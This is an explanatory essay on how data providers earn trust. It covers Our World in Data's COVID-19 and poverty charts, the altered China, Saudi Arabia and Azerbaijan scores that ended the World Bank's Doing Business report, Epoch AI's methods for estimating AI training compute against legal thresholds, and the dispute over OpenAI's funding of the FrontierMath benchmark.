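Our World in Data (2020) moved from the ECDC to Johns Hopkins in November 2020 to keep publishing daily updates. When Johns Hopkins was about to stop updating its figures, Our World in Data (2023) announced a return to the WHO, whose figures had become usable again. In both March 2020 and 2023, staff replaced the entire series instead of attaching the new source to the old one. This avoids false changes like the one that would result from joining SIPRI's old and new estimates for China.

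### The testing and vaccination databases

A country that tests few people will find few cases, however many people are infected. No international authority was collecting testing figures, so Our World in Data began to do it in March 2020, using government websites, press releases and officials' social media accounts. *A cross-country database of COVID-19 testing* (Hasell, Mathieu and colleagues, 2020), published in *Scientific Data*, describes the resulting database. By the end of August it covered 94 countries with 69% of the world's population and gave a source for every entry.

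Some governments counted people tested and others counted tests, so a person who took three tests counted once in some totals and three times in others. The team labeled each series with its unit. For some countries they relied on volunteers' copies of the official data, and every day they checked three randomly chosen entries against the originals. If they found a discrepancy, they changed the source for the whole series.

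These checks could show only that the database matched what governments had published. On August 8, 2020, for instance, Polish authorities removed 236,927 samples from their total. The database repeats the drop because the team's job was to record the official figure, and they could not independently check the new one. *A comparative analysis of infection and mortality in reassessing Africa's COVID-19 dynamic* relied on the testing data but described it as "only partially documented", and some countries were missing altogether.

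In late 2020 the team asked international health institutions whether they planned to track vaccinations worldwide. None did, so the team built that database too. Some governments announced their numbers only in video press conferences, which staff watched every day. The database eventually covered 210 countries and territories. The journal *Nature Human Behaviour* published a peer-reviewed paper about it in May 2021 (Ritchie 2021, *The Our World in Data COVID-19 vaccination dataset has been published*). More than 700 people contributed to the COVID-19 data through GitHub, a website for sharing code, by finding official sources, translating them and reporting errors.

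Even with official figures, some choices about how to present them were political. Our World in Data reported vaccinations in Israel and Palestine separately, which drew attention to the difference between them. It explained that the WHO, Johns Hopkins, the Israeli government and the Palestinian health ministry also separated the two. Following an established convention is a reasonable defense for a compiler, although the convention is itself a political choice made by others.

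### Who used the figures

Much of the evidence about who uses Our World in Data comes from its own team. Mathieu and colleagues say that the WHO adopted its vaccination data, and Ritchie lists the WHO, policymakers and the *New York Times* among its users. Other sources confirm some of this. *UN HDX COVID-19 Vaccinations* (2021), on the Humanitarian Data Exchange, a platform run by the UN's humanitarian office, names Our World in Data as the author of the figures. *Evidence of the importance of contact tracing in fighting COVID-19* also says that the United Nations, the White House and the WHO used Our World in Data's COVID-19 database.

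Opposing candidates in the 2020 US presidential election also used the charts, presumably choosing ones that suited them. Donald Trump held one up at an Oval Office meeting that spring, and Joe Biden posted an animated one in July.

The WHO used Our World in Data's vaccination data, so two well-known organizations could vouch for the same numbers, as with the warhead counts that SIPRI and the Federation of American Scientists both publish. Our World in Data's *Total COVID-19 vaccine doses administered per 100 people* now relies exclusively on the WHO for vaccination figures.

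### A grant from the British government

In March 2020 Roser asked an adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson for money to keep staff and pay for servers. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief aide, told officials to send £530,000 within 24 hours with "no procurement, no lawyers, no meetings, no delay", according to the BBC's *Dominic Cummings tried to bypass rules over £530k grant, emails suggest*. Civil servants worried about skipping the usual checks. Our World in Data then asked for more time to consult its trustees and signed an agreement at the end of April.

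The charity received the money in installments. Its entry in the Charity Commission's public register, *Global Change Data Lab*, shows government grants of £342,580 in 2020, £187,430 in 2021 and none in the following years. Together, the grants nearly equaled the £550,150 the charity spent in 2020.

The emails reflect worse on the government than on Our World in Data, which slowed the process down. The health department said officials had carried out due diligence, and Cummings defended trying to avoid it, saying that following due process "was killing people". Still, the charity was accepting money from a government while publishing figures that let voters compare that government's performance with others'. Anyone who suspected favoritism could check the British entries against the official sources, which is a better safeguard than an assurance from the charity.

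### The dispute over two centuries of poverty

Publishing its sources and code did little to protect Our World in Data from criticism of what it had chosen to show. In January 2019 Bill Gates shared a set of Roser's charts on Twitter. One showed that 94 of every 100 people lived in extreme poverty in 1820, compared with 10 in 2015. It defined extreme poverty as living on less than $1.90 a day, adjusted for differences in prices. The anthropologist Jason Hickel attacked the chart in a *Guardian* article, *Bill Gates says poverty is decreasing. He couldn't be more wrong* (2019).

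Hickel objected first to the early data. The World Bank's poverty estimates, which draw on household surveys, began only in 1981. For earlier periods, Roser relied on the economists François Bourguignon and Christian Morrisson, who had combined rough estimates of national income and of how people shared it. Hickel argued that these estimates could not measure poverty. A family might have had almost no money but lived decently by growing its own food and grazing animals on common land. If a colonial government took the land and the parents had to work in a mine, their recorded income could rise while their lives got worse.

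Hickel also thought $1.90 was far too low, and preferred a line of $7.40. The number of people below that line rose from about 3.2 billion in 1981 to 4.2 billion in 2013, but their share of the world's population fell from about 71% to 58% because the population grew from about 4.5 billion to 7.2 billion. Finally, he said that the chart made two centuries of colonial rule and global capitalism look like steady progress, and that most of the recent gains had come from China, which had not followed the free-market policies that Western lenders urged on poor countries.

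Joe Hasell and Roser replied in *How do we know the history of extreme poverty?* (2019) that historical income estimates include the value of what families grew and made for themselves, so a move from subsistence farming to paid work does not automatically count as a gain. They accepted that the early figures were uncertain, but pointed out that other evidence, such as child mortality, also suggests that most people in the past were very poor.

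Our World in Data was right about subsistence farming, the most damaging part of Hickel's case. Its answer on common land is weaker, because estimates of what a family consumed do not measure the loss of its right to use a forest. Its figure of 94% for extreme poverty in 1820 also turned out to be too precise. Our World in Data later adopted estimates by the economic historian Michail Moatsos, based on the cost of basic necessities, which put the share at about three-quarters of the world's population. That starting point is much lower, but the fall in extreme poverty since 1820 is still very large.

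The disagreement about the more recent period is less about accuracy, since the same data show a decline in the share of people below $7.40 and an increase in their number. A defender of the present economic order would probably chart the share and a critic the number, and that choice would be political even if neither recommended a policy. The charity's legal purposes require "strict political neutrality", but handling the data impartially does not settle which chart to put first.

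Critics can add that Gates's foundation funds the website and Gates liked the optimistic chart. There is no evidence that Gates influenced it, and Roser doesn't seem to think the lowest poverty line is enough. In 2024 he published a *New York Times* article called "We Need a New Global Measure for Poverty".

### An AI chart traced back to the developers

Our World in Data has a growing set of charts on AI, whose sources are less established than the WHO or the World Bank. One of them, *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, counts models by whether their authors work for companies, universities or other organizations. It would be useful to anyone arguing that companies have taken over AI research from universities.

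The chart is based on what developers publish, usually a paper or an announcement that identifies the people or organizations behind a model. Epoch AI adds the model to a database of more than 3,700. Epoch marks a model as notable if it meets at least one of five criteria, which cover advances on the best earlier results, citations, historical importance, more than a million monthly users and a training cost above a million dollars. Epoch also classifies the organizations. Our World in Data downloads the data, groups rare combinations of organizations as "Other", and draws the chart.

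The page includes many of the caveats a reader needs, more than most newspaper charts do. It credits Epoch "with major processing by Our World in Data", gives the criteria for notability, explains the groupings and notes that the 2026 figures are incomplete. But it does not explain how the criteria might affect the result. Companies are much more likely than universities to spend a million dollars on training or attract a million users, so the criteria could account for part of any rise in companies' share. The chart also cannot include models that companies never announced.

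The rules for classifying collaborations are also unclear. In its description, Epoch counts a model as a collaboration between companies and universities when each side has at least 30% of the authors. According to its notes, Our World in Data combines the types whenever Epoch lists several for one model. If nine of a model's ten authors work for a company and one works for a university, it is a company model by the 30% rule, but a collaboration by Our World in Data's rule if Epoch's entry lists both types. The page does not specify which rule takes precedence. It also gives two dates for the last update, March 12, 2025 and November 26, 2026.

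Affiliation is one of the easier facts to establish, because authors usually name their employers. Training compute is harder, because for many models the figure is Epoch's own estimate. If a chart uses the same dot for disclosed and estimated figures, readers cannot tell them apart.

Readers may miss these differences because they know Our World in Data's name. In 2024, about 6,000 articles in the world's media referred to it, and Wikipedia pages containing its charts had more than 600 million views, according to the charity's report. The White House cited it in that year's *Economic Report of the President*. Many people know it from figures on deaths or vaccinations, which usually rest on government records. If a journalist attributes a figure on AI to "Our World in Data", they may assume it has the same kind of source, when the figure is Epoch's and rests on whatever the developer chose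 to publish. Our World in Data's suggested citation names Epoch first, so this misunderstanding would arise only if the journalist left that name out.

Quoting both Our World in Data and Epoch would not add a second source, since the chart repeats any error in Epoch's entry for a model. A reader can follow the links to Epoch's database and then look up the developer's paper, but an outsider usually cannot check what the developer left out.

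## The World Bank's Doing Business report, which lost its credibility

The Federation of American Scientists, SIPRI, the IPCC and Our World in Data all publicly explain their methods, and people on opposite sides of policy disputes use their figures. That does not prove that explaining methods earns trust, because a provider that lost its users might also have explained its methods. Looking at a failure as well helps show which habits matter.

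The World Bank's Doing Business report had many of the same strengths as the successful data providers. In 2016 it had a published method, local experts around the world, rounds of review and a long run of yearly editions, but these evidently weren't enough to protect its credibility. One failure cannot show which missing safeguard would have saved the report, and the successful providers might look worse if investigators had searched their email as they searched the World Bank's.

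### How countries rose in the ranking

The World Bank belongs to its member governments and lends mainly to poorer ones. By 2019 its Doing Business ranking covered 190 countries and used 41 indicators on ten topics, such as starting a company, getting credit and paying taxes. According to the Bank's internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), about 60 staff and consultants wrote the questionnaires, sent them to respondents in each country and turned the answers into scores. The process used about 490,000 data points a year. Three layers of reviewers were supposed to approve the results, and staff across the Bank could comment on a draft before publication.

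The old framework scored regulation largely as written, as Mint's *Ease of doing business* (2026) explains, so a new law could improve a country's score and ranking before any firm noticed a difference. India rose 79 places in five years to reach 63rd in the 2020 edition, according to Swarajya's *World Bank Revises Down China's Ease of Doing Business 2018 Ranking*. Some of the improvement was real, since Mint reports that a company there can now register, enroll for tax and be ready to open a bank account within a week.

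The Oakland Institute, which had campaigned against the report, argued in its press release *A Landmark Victory* (2021) that the ranking pushed governments to dismantle labor rights and environmental safeguards to attract investors. Ranking quicker and cheaper procedures as better reflects a position in that dispute, even if every entry is accurate. Doing Business was therefore less neutral than a warhead count even before anyone altered its data.

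### China's rank in the 2018 edition

The 2017 edition ranked China 78th. During that year, senior Chinese officials repeatedly told the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, that the rank did not reflect their reforms. Kim and his chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, needed China's cooperation because they were trying to persuade member governments to put more capital into the Bank. Lawyers at WilmerHale, a firm the Bank had hired, reconstructed what happened next from emails, building access records and interviews (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*).

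On October 16, 2017, a leader of the Doing Business team approved the final report for printing, with China in 85th place. China had improved, but countries ranked near it had improved more. The next day, two of Kim's aides asked the team to calculate China's score with Hong Kong's data added. Hong Kong, which the report ranked separately, was 5th, and adding it would have lifted China to 70th.

Georgieva took over the matter on October 18 and ruled out using Hong Kong's data, for political reasons. Someone then suggested counting only the better of China's two surveyed cities, Beijing and Shanghai, instead of a weighted average. Staff found that this would raise other countries too. On October 19 the head of the Bank's research group recommended publishing the actual numbers with an explanation of China's progress. Instead, a few team leaders looked for entries they could change with some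 justification and without disturbing the rest of the table. They changed three, which affected China's results on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes.

| Version of the data | China's rank |
|---|---|
| 2017 edition, as published | 78 |
| 2018 edition, as approved for printing | 85 |
| 2018 edition with Hong Kong added (never published) | 70 |
| 2018 edition, as published on October 31, 2017 | 78 |
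| 2018 edition, as corrected in December 2020 | 85 |

The edits therefore raised China by seven places, back to its rank of the year before. Udayavani gives the published score as 65.3 out of 100, and Lokmat Times' *China's position in World Bank doing business report slumps by 7 places* gives the corrected score as 64.5.

One of the edits raised the score for a Chinese law on loans secured against property, which the team had first given only partial credit. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, so either score might have been defensible. But the team had looked only for doubtful entries that could be changed in China's favor, and that kind of selective review produces an unfair result even if each change can be defended. A reader who saw the three entries on their own would have had little reason to suspect anything.

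### Jordan, Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition

Doing Business also published a list of the countries that had improved most. In August 2019 a draft put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report who was by then a director in the Bank's research group, told the team to find a way to move Jordan down. He argued that a country under economic and social strain would not be a credible winner. An employee went to Jordan to recheck its reforms and found the data correct. The team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead, by adding a point for its treatment of debts and reducing the estimated time firms needed to comply with its new sales tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so its score changed as well, but its rank stayed at 16th.

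Azerbaijan lost points after Djankov suspected its government of influencing the local professionals who answered the questionnaires. The team confirmed most of the country's reforms, but at Djankov's direction it did not count those on three topics. BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* reports that, with the correct figures, Azerbaijan would have been among the top ten improvers and Saudi Arabia would not have come first.

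Djankov's suspicion had some basis, since a government that wants a better rank has a motive to pressure the people who supply the answers. He told the lawyers that he still thought the decision was correct. But he had overruled the only check anyone had made, and he had no written rule for discounting suspect reforms, only an unwritten precedent that others on the team did not recognize.

### Who ordered the changes

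The lawyers concluded that Georgieva and Djankov had pressed the team to change specific entries for China. They found no proof that Kim had directly ordered improper changes, but thought his aides were probably trying to achieve what they believed he wanted. Kim told them that his staff might have mistaken his wish to be informed for an instruction. Djankov denied any role in revising the 2018 edition. The lawyers did not believe him, partly because an email showed him approving the changes and door records placed him at the Bank's offices in Washington when he said he had mostly been in London.

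Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund, said that she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her, in a statement the IMF (2021) published the same day. In a letter that BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported, she denied that she had pressed staff because of the capital increase. She also said that she had blocked the Hong Kong proposal, according to Gulf Times. The lawyers agree, but they say she asked for a different solution in the same meeting.

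Two economists defended Kristalina Georgieva. Shanta Devarajan, who had helped oversee the report in 2017, said he never felt pressure to change China's scores. He said she had asked staff to verify China's numbers without compromising the report's integrity, and that the lawyers who investigated had left out that condition. Joseph Stiglitz, a former chief economist of the Bank, called the investigation "a hatchet job", as Rappler reported. Paul Romer, another former chief economist, disagreed. He told reporters that the intimidation "was real", according to The Jordan Times, and wrote in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that he had been right to worry about how easily someone could manipulate the rankings.

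The case against Georgieva depends partly on inference. The research group's head recalled her thanking him for doing his "bit for multilateralism", and took this to mean not angering China. Elsewhere the lawyers quote the remark with "part" instead of "bit", so the wording probably comes from memory. After its own review, the IMF's board expressed full confidence in her, but said only that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" an improper role, not that she did nothing wrong (Kurtenbach, 2021, *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*).

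The alterations themselves are much better established. Nine of the 15 team members whom World Bank auditors interviewed said that managers had pressed them, directly or indirectly, to manipulate data, and eight of the nine said they had manipulated it. Devarajan may be right that some individual changes corrected coding errors or required judgment, but that does not explain why the team reopened China's data after approving the report.

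### Why the reviews did not catch it

Doing Business had more formal checking than most providers of statistics, but the checks depended on reviewers wanting accurate data and managers letting them insist on it. Five of the nine irregular changes the auditors counted had passed through all three layers of review. Before the draft circulated, reviewers skipped steps for 37% of the topics in the 2018 edition and almost none in the 2020 edition, but the 2020 edition still contained altered data for three countries.

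The alterations came after colleagues across the Bank had seen the draft. The team made 112 changes at that stage over three editions, and the auditors found no documented approval by senior managers for any of them. The auditors also found that 11 people could unlock data for editing without leaving a record.

Staff who objected had little protection. Some were on short-term terms and could have lost the right to live in the United States if the Bank had not renewed their contracts. Djankov had told a team meeting that he would find out if anyone complained about him to the ethics office, according to Machen and colleagues. Nobody on the team reported the problem to the research group's managers until June 2020, after he had left.

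The Bank announced the irregularities and paused the report that August, corrected the figures in December, and hired WilmerHale the following month. On September 16, 2021, it released the lawyers' findings and closed Doing Business, giving as its first reason that "trust in the research of the World Bank Group is vital" (World Bank, 2021). The IPCC had also called in outside reviewers after its error about the Himalayan glaciers, and it survived. But the IPCC's error came from carelessness, whereas people working for the Bank's leaders had asked for a better result for China, so tighter procedures would have been a less convincing answer.

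### Governments as owners, clients and subjects

The Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021) describes Bank insiders as acting under pressure from governments. Machen and colleagues are more careful, writing that officials often took a legitimate interest in their countries' ranks and accusing no government of wrongdoing. Chinese officials complained and lobbied, as officials of many countries did. Their complaints became dangerous because the people who received them needed something from China and could also give orders to the staff who calculated its rank.

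The Bank also sold advice to its richer and middle-income members, including advice on the reforms that Doing Business measured. Saudi Arabia had several such contracts. In January 2019 Djankov predicted in a speech there that the Bank's advice would bring large gains in the ranking, and nine months later his team altered the data to put the country first. After China's disappointing result in the 2018 edition, the Bank's leaders arranged advisory projects to help it do better. The lawyers do not allege that any country bought a rank, but they warn that the arrangement could look like a way to pay for one. AI companies that supply models, data or money to the people who measure them are in a similar position.

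SIPRI's board and editors separate Swedish ministers from its published figures, but Kim's aides could call the Doing Business team to a meeting the next day. Chinese officials made their case to Kim and Georgieva in private, whereas IPCC delegates have to request changes in front of rival delegations. Jordan's government could not have known that World Bank staff were looking for reasons to take it off the top of a list.

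Publishing a single rank increased the temptation to manipulate the data. Many countries in the middle of the table had nearly equal scores, so an extra 0.8 points moved China past seven of them. An error of that size in SIPRI's estimate of a country's military spending would attract little notice, but in Doing Business three small edits were enough to change the headline from China falling to China holding steady.

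### B-READY, the replacement

The Bank launched a successor, Business Ready (B-READY), in 2024. It covers ten topics, from opening a firm to insolvency. Each topic's score is the average of three parts, which measure the regulations, the public services that support them, and how efficiently both work in practice. The Bank now surveys firms as well as consulting experts. The second edition, published at the end of 2025, covered 101 economies and drew on 58,000 firms and 5,000 experts, according to Rewmi's *Climat Des Affaires*.

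The World Bank's *General Methodology* promises public access to the detailed data, clear approval procedures and results that others can replicate. WilmerHale had recommended opening the underlying data to outside researchers, which would have made the changes to China's entries easier to question. Mint calls B-READY a redesign to close the loophole that discredited Doing Business, and says its firm surveys set a higher bar. The surveys address one weakness of the old report, its reliance on laws as written, but they would not have stopped the edits, because staff changed the data after the answers had come in. Public data is a better protection against such changes, if outsiders recalculate the scores.

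The Bank has also dropped the official ranking table. Norman Loayza, who directs the team, told Reuters that "we actually don't even use the word rank in the report", as ThePrint reported. Readers still rank countries. The head of a Philippine government agency welcomed his country's place as 53rd out of 101, according to The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026). AzRanking's *World Bank's Business Ready 2025 Report highly rates Azerbaijan's financial services* ranks Azerbaijan first for financial services. Even Site Selection's *New World Bank Business Ready Rankings Offer a More Transparent Version*, which welcomes the greater openness, sorts the scores into top-ten lists.

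Unofficial rankings were predictable, because anyone can sort comparable scores in a spreadsheet. Small differences still decide places in them, and Rewmi's African table puts Morocco second with 63.44 points and Mauritius third with 63.20. Without an official overall rank, governments can dispute many scores but have no single number to manipulate, which probably makes interference somewhat less tempting. The same governments still own the Bank, however. B-READY has also had little chance to face the pressure that ended Doing Business, since its first edition covered only 50 economies and left out Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan.

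## Epoch AI and estimates of AI trends

World Bank staff had the correct Doing Business scores before they altered them, but Epoch AI often has to estimate how much computing power was used for leading AI models because many developers don't publish it. Its database of models, which Our World in Data draws on, therefore mixes reported figures with estimates. The accuracy of these estimates matters because some laws now depend on the amount of computing power used.

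### Counting the operations

Training compute is a count of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A language model learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer runs the model forward to make a prediction. This takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The computer then works backward to calculate how to change the parameters, which takes about four more. The total is about six operations per parameter per token:

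training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. At six operations per parameter per token, this implies that the 405-billion-parameter model was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. An outsider who doubts the estimate has only the parameter count and the token count to check.

For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should include only the active ones. If a model is trained on the same text twice, both passes count. According to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods, Epoch prefers this approach whenever it has enough information. Developers usually keep both inputs to the formula secret for closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service.

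### Counting the chips

The alternative is to start from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilization

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. OpenAI reported, for example, that training the larger version of its ImageGPT model took about 2,500 days of work by one V100 chip. A V100 can do up to 125 trillion operations a second in the number format that Epoch assumed OpenAI had used. Assuming 30% utilization, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ operations.

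A hypothetical case shows how much utilization matters. Suppose a company runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, and each can do 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed they would do 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, but at 50% utilization they would do 1.6 × 10²⁶, and at 30% they would do 9.3 × 10²⁵. California's law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶ operations, so this run would cross the threshold only if utilization were above about 32%.

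Epoch AI treats a utilization rate of 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs. Its *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* collects reported rates from 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 to 62% for a Google system. Utilization has much the same role here as the average number of warheads per missile in the Federation of American Scientists' count, since neither is visible in satellite images.

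### Working backward from test scores

If the developer reveals neither the model's size nor its hardware, Epoch can try to infer compute from performance. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known, and uses that curve to estimate compute from the model's score. It then takes the median of the estimates across benchmarks.

Epoch tested this method by hiding the known figure for a model and estimating it from the others. Four of the results follow.

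| Model | Known compute | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama-3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |

Across all the tests, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. The method wrongly placed Qwen-2.5 72B above the European Union AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute. When Epoch hid the whole Llama 3 family at once, the method also wrongly placed one of those models above the threshold, estimating 2.0 × 10²⁵ when the true figure was 6.3 × 10²⁴.

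Epoch's compute estimates for newer models are probably too high more often than too low. Developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same compute, so a recent model can look as if it used more than it did. Epoch limits this error by comparing only with fairly efficient models, but it thinks the closed models it was estimating were probably even more efficient. It does not use the method for reasoning models, which may score well because they do extra computation while answering.

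Epoch labels its estimates by confidence. It expects, with 90% probability, that the true figure lies within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, 10 of a "likely" one and 31 of a "speculative" one. Each label covers a model's parameters and dataset size as well as its compute, and reflects whichever is least certain. Epoch estimates the training compute of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and marks it speculative. Taken literally, the label implies a range from about 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁷, which starts well below the European threshold and ends far above the Californian one. The labels are not always consistent. The guide gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because it depends on secondhand reports about hardware and training time, but Epoch marks the same model "likely" in a 2026 table.

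### How the estimates have fared

Epoch has had much less to check its estimates against than the Federation, which can compare its American estimates with official totals. In Epoch's mid-2025 list of 33 models at or above 10²⁵ operations, only one figure comes directly from a developer's announcement (1.0 × 10²⁵ for Inflection-2). Eight models have no figure, only a judgment that they must have reached that threshold.

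Developers sometimes give partial information about training compute. Inflection, an AI company, said that its next model used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. If that model used at least as much as Inflection-2, as Epoch assumes, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, close to Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵. But this is weak support, since Inflection did not train GPT-4 and may have relied on the same secondhand reports as Epoch. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". Similar comments about Claude 3.7 Sonnet led Epoch to estimate that it took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations, a ninefold range.

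The clearest sign of a large error concerns GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch used benchmark scores to estimate its training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵. *GPT 4.5*, a web page of notes, quotes a later discussion in which Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, described needing more than one cluster of chips for the model and "aiming for another 10x jump". Ten times Epoch's figure for GPT-4 would be 2.1 × 10²⁶, more than three times its estimate for GPT-4.5. But Tootoonchian was describing an aim and may have been including gains in efficiency, so his remark does not establish the true figure.

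Epoch AI's later work also suggests that its old estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute was too low. Epoch concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but its published figure for GPT-5 is slightly higher than the old figure for GPT-4.5. A reader who compared the two figures would rank the models in the wrong order. As with SIPRI's spending data, it is safest to compare figures from the same edition.

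The method could be expected to fail for GPT-4.5, which many people considered disappointing, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A method that infers compute from performance will underestimate the compute of a model that used a great deal of it without performing much better.

A rival set of estimates would help in checking Epoch's, but Epoch says it has no close counterpart. SIPRI's estimates for China, by contrast, can be compared with those from Johns Hopkins APL, which disagree.

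An error that would ruin a warhead count may matter little for a trend. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the largest training runs grow by a factor of 4.6 each year. At that rate, an error by a factor of 2.2 equals about six months of growth. Scattered errors of that size would barely change a ten-year trend, although recent estimates that were consistently too high or too low could distort its latest part. The same error matters much more when deciding whether a particular model is over a legal limit.

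### Legal thresholds

Lawmakers use training compute to set thresholds partly because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. The EU's AI Act treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing "systemic risks". President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same threshold later that year.

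There is little evidence about whether Epoch's figures influenced these numbers. Its first paper on compute trends was already public, so the drafters could have read it. But the paid work for the EU's AI Office that Epoch lists dates from 2025 and 2026, after the Act became law in 2024. In its report on its 2025 work, Epoch AI (2026) mentions briefings for members of Congress and British officials but does not claim credit for any threshold.

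Epoch's clearer contribution has been to estimate how many models a threshold would cover. The first model it estimated to exceed 10²⁶ operations was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. In May 2025 Epoch projected future counts under three assumptions about investment.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
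| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

Even in the conservative scenario, a fixed threshold that once covered only a few companies' largest models covers dozens of models within five years. A regulator would have to supervise them all or keep raising the threshold. The projections leave out models that companies never announce and count all versions built on one training run as a single model. A law that counted each version separately would cover more models.

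Counting the models already over a threshold is also difficult. Besides the 33 models on its 2025 list, Epoch named 22 that it believed were below 10²⁵ but could not rule out. Even if every figure on the main list was right, the true count could have been anywhere from 33 to 55.

A developer knows how much compute it has used, so officials can apply these laws without Epoch. Outsiders need the estimates to identify companies that probably should have come forward but have not. They also have to check that the estimate and the law count the same compute. California's law, for example, includes compute used to fine-tune a model after its main training, whereas Epoch records fine-tuning in a separate column.

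Neither measure covers most of the compute that goes into developing a model. Epoch's figures are for the final training run. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 10%, paid for the final runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and other research. Including experiments, GPT-5 may have needed more compute than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller. A threshold based on the final run could therefore miss a company that was moving quickly by experimenting more.

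### Closed models in 2026

In Epoch's 2026 table, the training-compute column is blank for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest closed models that spring. It is also blank for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download, so some of the gaps may only mean that Epoch had not yet made an estimate. But each estimation method has been difficult to apply to the closed models. Their developers do not publish the number of parameters or tokens, reliable leaks about hardware are rare, and the benchmark method does not suit reasoning models. Epoch could still publish a speculative figure for each, but a range from one thirty-first of the estimate to 31 times the estimate would not help a regulator much.

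Epoch has instead put more effort into measuring the computing power of whole companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced estimates for five developers in September: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's superintelligence unit and SpaceXAI. The estimates cover the chips each company uses for research and for serving customers, including rented chips. Another project tracks large data centers using satellite images and building permits. This is closer to how the Federation counts missile silos. It also depends less on the companies' cooperation, because a building that draws as much power as a city is hard to hide.

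These totals cannot replace the missing figures for individual models. A company's computing power limits the size of its largest training run, just as a country's plutonium limits its number of warheads, but the actual figures can be far below those limits. If OpenAI's 2024 spending is typical, an analyst who assumed that a company used all its research compute to train released models would overestimate the compute used to train them tenfold.

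### FrontierMath and its sponsor

Epoch also writes tests for AI models. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems. Most would take a specialist several hours, and some would take several days. A model answers by submitting a short program that outputs the solution, so a computer can mark it. Epoch keeps nearly all the problems private, because a model that had seen the answers in training could score well without being able to solve the problems.

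Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024. On December 20 OpenAI presented its o3 model and claimed it scored about 25%. The same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of its paper. The first four versions had not mentioned that support. The next month a contractor on the project complained on the forum LessWrong, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians had not known about the funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements and followed instructions not to discuss the problems by email, apparently to keep the problems from AI companies.

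The details came out over the following days. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions. Epoch could test any company's models but could not share the questions with OpenAI's competitors without OpenAI's written permission. For 50 of the problems, OpenAI would receive only the questions, so that Epoch could test OpenAI's models independently. But Epoch was still finalizing that set, and Epoch's lead mathematician wrote on Reddit that he could not yet vouch for the 25% score, although he personally believed it.

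Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologized and said that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train on the problems. Fortune (2025) reported that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the public presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems, by testing many small experimental models on them and keeping the changes that raised the score. Its competitors could not do this. A written agreement would not have settled the matter, because outsiders could not have checked whether OpenAI kept to it.

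Epoch's explanations of its silence are not quite consistent. Besiroglu said the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the problems. The later statement said that Epoch had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but could not name OpenAI publicly without permission. In June 2025 Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that it had disclosed OpenAI's funding to contributors who asked. By any of these accounts, Epoch could have told the mathematicians more than it did.

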